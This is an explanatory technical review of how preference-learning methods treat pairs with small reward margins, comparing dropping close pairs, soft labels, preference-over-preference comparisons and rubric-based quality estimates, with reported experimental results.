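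In *DARC*, Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026) use the spread of a reward model's scores under perturbation as a proxy for disagreement among people. They acknowledge that the guarantees they prove for independent human ratings don't automatically apply to this proxy, and they compare it with held-out human ratings. An oversensitive reward model could produce a wide spread for an answer that everyone likes equally.

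Image recognition allows a more direct test because some datasets have many human labels per image. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026) concludes that model uncertainty largely does not track human ambiguity. On two benchmarks, the correlation between a single model's uncertainty and human disagreement was 0.24 to 0.55. The match was better on the benchmark whose training labels came from majority votes.

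*Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift* (2026) estimated data uncertainty and model uncertainty for photographs of faces. Human disagreement correlated with data uncertainty at 0.657 and with model uncertainty at 0.586. The first correlation is reliably higher, but not by much, so faces with high model uncertainty were often ones that people also found hard to label. Separating the two kinds of uncertainty is harder for reward models because their training data usually contain only one label per pair.

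## Whether small-margin pairs carry usable information

Training results give indirect evidence about what small margins mean. If most small margins come from noise or stylistic cues, dropping the close pairs from the training data should produce better models. If they reflect real closeness between the responses, keeping the pairs and softening their labels should work better, because a target of 60 per cent describes a close pair more accurately than a target of 100 per cent.

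Experiments support both predictions. But the studies measure margins differently, so a pair that one study would drop as too close may be among the clearest in another.

### Ratings, scores and implied scores

Some studies take the margin from ratings, subtracting one answer's grade from the other's. Others use the scores of a reward model. A third kind of margin comes from the policy itself. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, and treats

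β · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

as the answer's score. An answer therefore scores high if training has made it more likely than it was under the reference model. With β = 0.1, making the chosen answer 20 times as likely and the rejected one a twentieth as likely produces an implied margin of about 0.6.

A small value means something different for each kind of margin. Two responses may get equal ratings only because the scale is coarse. A reward-model margin may be small because a style bonus has cancelled a real difference in quality. An implied margin may be small because the policy has not learned the pair yet, and before DPO training starts, every implied margin is exactly zero.

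In *Less is More*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) compared two of these measures on UltraFeedback, a public dataset of about 61,000 pairs with ratings from GPT-4. The margins of a Skywork reward model correlated only weakly with the implied margins of a small policy. Some pairs with strongly positive implied margins had strongly negative reward-model margins. A result about pairs with small margins on one measure is therefore weak evidence about pairs with small margins on the other.

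### The case for dropping close pairs

In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue for dropping small-margin pairs. They train a reward model on all the data, sort the pairs by the absolute size of the margin it assigns them, and train a new reward model on the pairs with the largest margins.

Their argument starts from the single label that each pair usually has. Suppose a share p of annotators prefers the chosen answer, and the margin is m. An ideal loss would give the two possible labels the weights p and 1 − p, but a single label puts all the weight on the chosen answer. The difference between the two losses is

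(1 − p) · m.

Lin and colleagues square this error, average it over the dataset and split the result into two factors:

[Var(p) + (1 − E(p))²] · E(m²).

They conclude that the error is smallest when preferences are strong and uniform. But their split treats p and m as independent, which conflicts with their assumption that p = σ(m). Using that assumption directly gives the squared error for each pair.

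| Margin | Share who prefer the chosen answer | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.2 | 55% | 0.008 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.036 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.072 |
| 1.28 | 78% | 0.078 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.057 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.005 |

The error is largest at a margin of 1.28 and vanishes at zero. Their own formula agrees. If every pair in a dataset had the same margin, raising it from 0.2 to 1 would make the error nine times as large. The derivation thus favours very large margins, but it gives no reason to remove the closest pairs first. (It also assumes that the label always goes to the more popular answer. With randomly drawn annotators, the average squared error is p(1 − p)m², which peaks at a margin of 2.4.)

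The experiments are more persuasive. Lin and colleagues used Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data to train reward models and then policies. They used GPT-4 to measure how often a policy's answer beat the dataset's chosen answer.

| Model | No preference training | All pairs | Best random subset | Best filtered subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 44.1% | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% (40% of pairs) |
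| Llama 2 7B | 53.1% | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% (60% of pairs) |
| Mistral 7B | 47.1% | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% (50% of pairs) |

Filtered subsets scored 5 to 11 points higher than the full data. The table overstates the results for both filtered and random subsets, because it shows the best of several sizes, and with 512 test prompts each figure has a standard error of about two points. Still, filtering beat random selection at nearly every size. Reward models trained instead on the pairs with the smallest margins had accuracy below 50 per cent.

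It is less clear that cleaner labels caused the improvement. On test pairs, the filtered reward models were about as accurate as those trained on random subsets. The average probability implied by their margins rose. Lin and colleagues call this higher "calibrated accuracy", but higher confidence at the same accuracy isn't better calibration. Wider margins could have helped by themselves, since Razin and colleagues found that policies learn faster from scores that vary more. Multiplying the full-data reward model's scores by a constant would test this.

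Deng and colleagues separated close pairs from pairs where the margin contradicts the label. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model with DPO on 2,000 pairs at a time, chosen by reward-model margin or by implied margin. The table gives win rates according to GPT-4.

| Training pairs | Summaries | Helpful and harmless dialogue | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.5% | 84.3% | 82.9% |
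| Reward-model margin: most positive | 66.3% | 82.3% | 91.2% |
| Reward-model margin: near zero | 42.0% | 76.5% | 73.3% |
| Reward-model margin: most negative | 22.0% | 69.8% | 25.8% |
| Implied margin: most positive | 30.8% | 92.3% | 89.8% |
| Implied margin: near zero | 43.0% | 81.3% | 77.1% |
| Implied margin: most negative | 19.8% | 32.0% | 37.0% |

Pairs with near-zero margins lowered results by 3 to 10 points compared with random pairs, while the most negative pairs lowered them by 15 to 57. Most of the loss therefore came from pairs in which the rejected response scored much higher than the chosen one. Lin and colleagues' filter uses the absolute margin, so it would keep these pairs.

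On summaries, the pairs with the most positive implied margins did worse than those with margins near zero, while the pairs with the most positive reward-model margins did much better. Deng and colleagues recommend selecting pairs with large positive margins by both measures. This selection reached 83.3, 90.3 and 91.7 per cent.

### A biased filter

A reward model's margins are not an impartial way to pick out the pairs that show its bias, because the bias changes the margins. For example, the model might add 0.6 to the score of an answer with bullet points, while the filter drops every pair with an absolute margin below 0.5.

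| Pair | Quality difference | Effect of bullet points | Margin | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither answer has bullet points | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | Dropped |
| Only the better answer has them | 0.4 | +0.6 | 1.0 | Kept |
| Only the worse answer has them | 0.4 | −0.6 | −0.2 | Dropped |
| Equally good, and one has them | 0 | ±0.6 | ±0.6 | Kept |

In every remaining pair with a difference in quality, the better answer has bullet points. Training a new reward model on these pairs would push it to favour bullet points more than the first model's training did. The new model's larger margins would look like clearer preferences, and a second round of filtering could strengthen the bias further.

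Lin and colleagues checked whether filtering encouraged some unwanted behaviours, including sycophancy. Reward models trained on filtered data favoured these behaviours slightly less overall, though the results fluctuated with the amount of data. The check did not cover length or formatting. Using a different reward model as the filter helps only if it doesn't share the bias, and many reward models are trained on the same public datasets.

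Equally good pairs with large margins can even be the most useful ones to train on, if their labels are right. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, create such pairs by changing an answer's style while trying to preserve its substance. They then pick the winner at random, which teaches the policy that the style doesn't matter. A pair to which the policy already gives a margin of zero has no effect. Under simplifying assumptions about the policy and the data, the expected reduction in reliance on the style is proportional to

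m · tanh(m/2).

The expected benefit is 0.08 for a pair with a margin of 0.4 and 1.52 for a pair with a margin of 2, or about 19 times as much. In experiments that included language models, selected pairs reduced reliance on stylistic cues about as much as a larger number of randomly chosen pairs. The method works because the researchers know that the answers in each pair are equally good. A filter based only on margin size can't distinguish large margins produced by quality from those produced by style.

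### Soft labels for close pairs

*Margin Matching Preference Optimization*, from 2024, keeps close pairs and changes their targets. If g is the gap between the two answers' ratings, the target probability is

p = σ(γg),

where γ sets how quickly a larger gap approaches certainty. Training then uses the same loss as *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, with p as the target.

The study used γ = 0.5 and ratings from 1 to 10 for its reward models. A pair of answers rated 8 and 7 gets a target of σ(0.5), or 62 per cent, and a pair rated 10 and 1 gets 99 per cent. If the reward model gives the first pair a margin of 2, which implies 88 per cent, an ordinary label would push the margin higher, whereas the soft label would pull it down towards 0.5.

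The study compared soft labels with dropping close pairs. It trained Gemma 7B on GPT-4's ratings from UltraFeedback and, separately, on votes for answers on Reddit. The scores come from MT-bench, a chat benchmark in which GPT-4 grades answers from 1 to 10.

| Training | UltraFeedback ratings | Reddit votes |
|---|---|---|
| None on preferences | 6.84 | 6.84 |
| DPO on all pairs | 7.40 | 6.49 |
| DPO, gap above 0 | 6.93 (94% of pairs) | – |
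| DPO, gap above 1 | 7.03 (58%) | 6.76 (83%) |
| DPO, gap above 2 | 7.07 (35%) | 7.04 (74%) |
| DPO, gap above 5 | – | 7.08 (57%) |
| Soft labels on all pairs | 7.53 | 7.23 |

Dropping close pairs helped when the preferences came from Reddit votes and hurt when they came from GPT-4's ratings. A gap of one or two votes can easily be chance, whereas a gap of one point on GPT-4's scale is more likely to reflect a judgement about the answers. Soft labels did best in both columns. Making every target less certain by the same amount lowered the UltraFeedback score to 7.12, so the benefit of soft labels probably depends on matching each target to its pair.

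The UltraFeedback comparison is weaker evidence than it appears. Removing only the 6 per cent of pairs with equal ratings lowered the score by 0.47, more than three times the advantage of soft labels over ordinary DPO. Such a large effect from so few pairs suggests that scores vary considerably between training runs.

Soft labels also roughly halved the average gap between confidence and accuracy on older human preference datasets, from 0.198 to 0.097. This supports the closeness view more directly than a chat benchmark does. But the targets depend on a parameter, γ, that the researchers tuned for validation accuracy, rather than on measured choice rates. For policies trained on UltraFeedback, they used a γ of 2.2 with the 2-billion-parameter model and 1.1 with the larger ones, so the same one-point gap became a 90 per cent preference for the smaller model and a 75 per cent preference for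 the larger ones.

Softening cannot make pairs useful if they contain almost no signal. In an artificial task, *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) shrank all the true margins by the same factor. When the margins became too small, learning failed, even with a better choice of which answers to compare.

Close pairs may also contain useful information that has little to do with the comparison. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, divided UltraFeedback by rating gap and trained policies with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each part. Performance fell as the gaps narrowed. But when they used DPO for the clearer pairs and then trained the policy to imitate the chosen answers in the close ones, the close pairs improved the result. Because imitation ignores the rejected answer, this gain is evidence that the chosen answers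 were good examples, but not that they were better than the rejected ones.

### Comparing one preference with another

Soft labels need ratings. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, 2025) instead ask annotators which of two preferences is stronger. An annotator might say that A beats B by more than C beats D, even if the two pairs are responses to different prompts. These comparisons supply the information about preference strength that binary labels lack.

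If m_s is the margin of the stronger preference and m_w that of the weaker one, the loss is

−log σ(m_s − m_w).

The method treats m_w, the weaker pair's margin, as a constant, because the model could otherwise lower the loss by reversing the weaker preference. If the stronger margin is 0.8 and the weaker is 0.5, the gradient on the stronger margin has magnitude 1 − σ(0.3), or 0.43, compared with 0.31 under the ordinary loss. The researchers also limit m_w to a fixed range to keep training stable.

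The experiments compared two ways of pairing preferences. Random pairing makes strong preferences appear more often on the stronger side, which is the only side that the loss trains. The other method represents every preference equally by matching each one with weaker ones. The results below are for a 3-billion-parameter model and comparisons derived from UltraFeedback's ratings. Win rates are against ordinary DPO, as judged by a larger reward model.

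| Training | Accuracy on test pairs | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 71.2% | – |
| DPO with rating gaps as margins | 71.9% | 61.3% |
| Random pairing | 71.1% | 62.4% |
| Equal representation | 80.0% | 57.8% |

Equal representation raised accuracy mainly on close pairs. Their labels must therefore follow some pattern that carries over to new pairs, since pure noise would be unpredictable. But the policy trained with equal representation wrote worse answers than the one trained with random pairing. Chittepu and colleagues suggest that it overfitted noisy weak preferences. Another possibility is that it learned consistent style preferences in the ratings, which came from language models. This would improve accuracy on new labels from the same source.

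A check with meaningless comparison labels gives more reason to doubt that small-margin pairs carry usable information. Accuracy under equal representation rose slightly, but win rates fell for both methods. The extra accuracy seems to come from how often weak preferences appeared rather than from information about their strength.

With GPT-4.1 as the annotator and 5,000 preferences, random pairing won 62.2 per cent of comparisons with ordinary DPO, while rating gaps won 56.9 per cent. The study had no human annotators, so whether people can reliably compare two preferences remains untested.

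### The margin a pair should have and the margin it has

Researchers have given developers two apparently contradictory pieces of advice: select pairs with large reward-model margins, and select pairs with small implied margins. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, explain the conflict by treating the reward model's margin as a target and the implied margin as the policy's progress towards it. Their measure of alignment potential is

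|reward-model margin| − |implied margin|.

| Reward-model margin | Implied margin | Select for a large reward-model margin? | Select for a small implied margin? | Alignment potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.8 | Yes | No | 0.2 |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | No | Yes | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | Yes | Yes | 2.5 |

The policy has little left to learn from the first two pairs, although one has large margins and the other small ones. The third pair has a clear target that the policy has not yet reached.

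The absolute values guard against mistakes by the reward model. In one pair from the training data, the reward model preferred a wrong answer by 6.2, while the policy preferred the correct answer by 5.5. Subtracting the signed margins gives 6.2 − (−5.5) = 11.7, nearly seven times the dataset's average on that measure, so the pair would rank among the best. With absolute values, the potential is only 0.7, below the average of about 1.3. But a pair on which the policy is confidently wrong also gets a low potential, so the method discards a pair that could correct the policy.

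Training on the 40 per cent of pairs with the highest potential beat training on a random 40 per cent, raising the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval by 2.5 points for one model and 6.2 for another. A pair's potential can't exceed its reward-model margin, so this method also tends to drop close pairs, and its gains don't show that those pairs are useful.

Huang and colleagues calculated the implied margins in this experiment from β times the average log-probability per token, which measures how typical an answer is of the model's output before preference training. They did not use DPO's implied margins, which are all zero at the start. The ranking depends only on the reward model when β is very small and only on the policy when β is very large.

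### Estimating quality from criteria

Another approach is to measure each answer better before comparing it with others. Rubric rewards usually add up the points for the criteria an answer meets, so answers that meet different criteria can have equal totals, which hides any difference between them.

Yazdani and colleagues replace the total with an estimate of the answer's quality z. They use the two-parameter model with the cumulative normal distribution Φ instead of the logistic function, so the answer passes criterion j with probability

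Φ(a_j(z − b_j)).

A small network predicts each criterion's discrimination a_j and difficulty b_j from the prompt and the criterion's text. The reward is the most probable z given all the verdicts and a normal prior centred on zero. The method keeps updating the network to fit new verdicts as the policy improves.

Suppose a rubric for advice about a medicine has three criteria worth one point each:

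- The answer states what the medicine is for (discrimination 1, difficulty −1).
- It gives the usual dose (discrimination 0.5, difficulty 0).
- It warns about an interaction with another medicine the patient takes (discrimination 2, difficulty 1).

With a prior standard deviation of 1, the estimates are as follows.

| Purpose | Dose | Interaction | Points | Estimated quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
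| Pass | Pass | Fail | 2 | 0.27 |
| Pass | Fail | Pass | 2 | 1.02 |
| Fail | Pass | Pass | 2 | 0.68 |
| Fail | Fail | Pass | 1 | 0.52 |

The three answers that each have two points get different rewards. An answer that passes only the interaction criterion gets a higher reward than one that passes the other two, because weak answers rarely pass a hard, sharply discriminating criterion. But discrimination measures how strongly a verdict indicates quality, not how much the criterion matters to the patient.

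The estimates are also imprecise, with standard deviations of about 0.4 to 0.6. The gap between 1.02 and 0.68 is smaller than that, but GRPO would treat it as real and might magnify it. Breaking ties this way creates small margins that may or may not be worth training on.

GPT-5.5 supplied the verdicts during training. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with the new reward met 75.1 per cent of criteria, averaged over four datasets, compared with 73.4 per cent when trained with point totals. Two other base models showed almost no difference (−0.2 and +0.1 points), and each condition had only one training run. A version with every discrimination set to 1 predicted held-out verdicts almost as well, so most of the predictive accuracy probably comes from the difficulty estimates.

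Yazdani and colleagues saw a clearer benefit in the number of judge requests, which they roughly halved by judging only the criteria with the most Fisher information about the current answers. The average score stayed within 0.1 points of ordinary GRPO with every criterion judged.

### When verdicts share a bias

The quality estimate relies on local independence, the assumption that an answer's verdicts are independent once we know its quality. A judge that is lenient towards long answers violates this assumption. If three criteria each have a discrimination of 1 and a difficulty of 0, one pass gives an estimate of 0.51 and three passes give 0.94. If length alone caused all three passes, the model would count the same fact about the answer three times.

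Yazdani and colleagues tested the assumption by measuring how much verdicts still depended on one another after accounting for estimated quality. The estimate explained 73 to 85 per cent of the dependence between pairs of criteria, and the remainder was concentrated among criteria with similar wording. This test can catch a bias that affects a few criteria, but a bias that affects all of them would become part of the estimated quality and leave little dependence to detect.

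They also deliberately corrupted verdicts. When the errors affected only some criteria, the new reward stayed closer to the uncorrupted one than a simple count of passed criteria did. When the judge was lenient towards long answers, the simple count did slightly better.

### One scale for separate queries

Yazdani and colleagues estimate quality relative to each prompt's own rubric, so a value of 1 need not mean the same on two prompts. Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, use shared criteria to solve that problem for search results. An LLM judge first compares the documents found for one query, which gives each document i a Bradley–Terry score θ_i. It then checks every document against five criteria that are the same for all queries, from being on topic to treating the subject thoroughly. For query j, the model sets

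P(document i passes criterion c) = σ(γ_c(τ_j·θ_i + α_j − β_c)),

where γ_c is the criterion's discrimination and β_c its difficulty. The offset α_j fixes the arbitrary zero point of the query's scores, and τ_j fixes their scale.

The scale τ_j ranged from 0.86 to 2.72 between the 5th and 95th percentiles of queries on one benchmark, so the same raw margin of 0.5 would become 0.43 on one query and 1.36 on another. Calibration raised the correlation between a query's average score and its average human grade from 0.54 to 0.80.

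The criteria also passed a check of local independence. The average correlation between verdicts fell from 0.60 to 0.12 after accounting for the calibrated score. As with rubric rewards, this check could miss a bias that affects every criterion.

Schmidt and colleagues evaluated search systems and did not train a policy. Their calibration would help little with GRPO, because GRPO's advantages don't depend on α_j or τ_j. It could help more with filtering preference pairs, because the filters described above apply a single cut-off to margins from many prompts. But calibration never changes the order of answers to the same query, so it can't correct a pair that the judge ranked by style.
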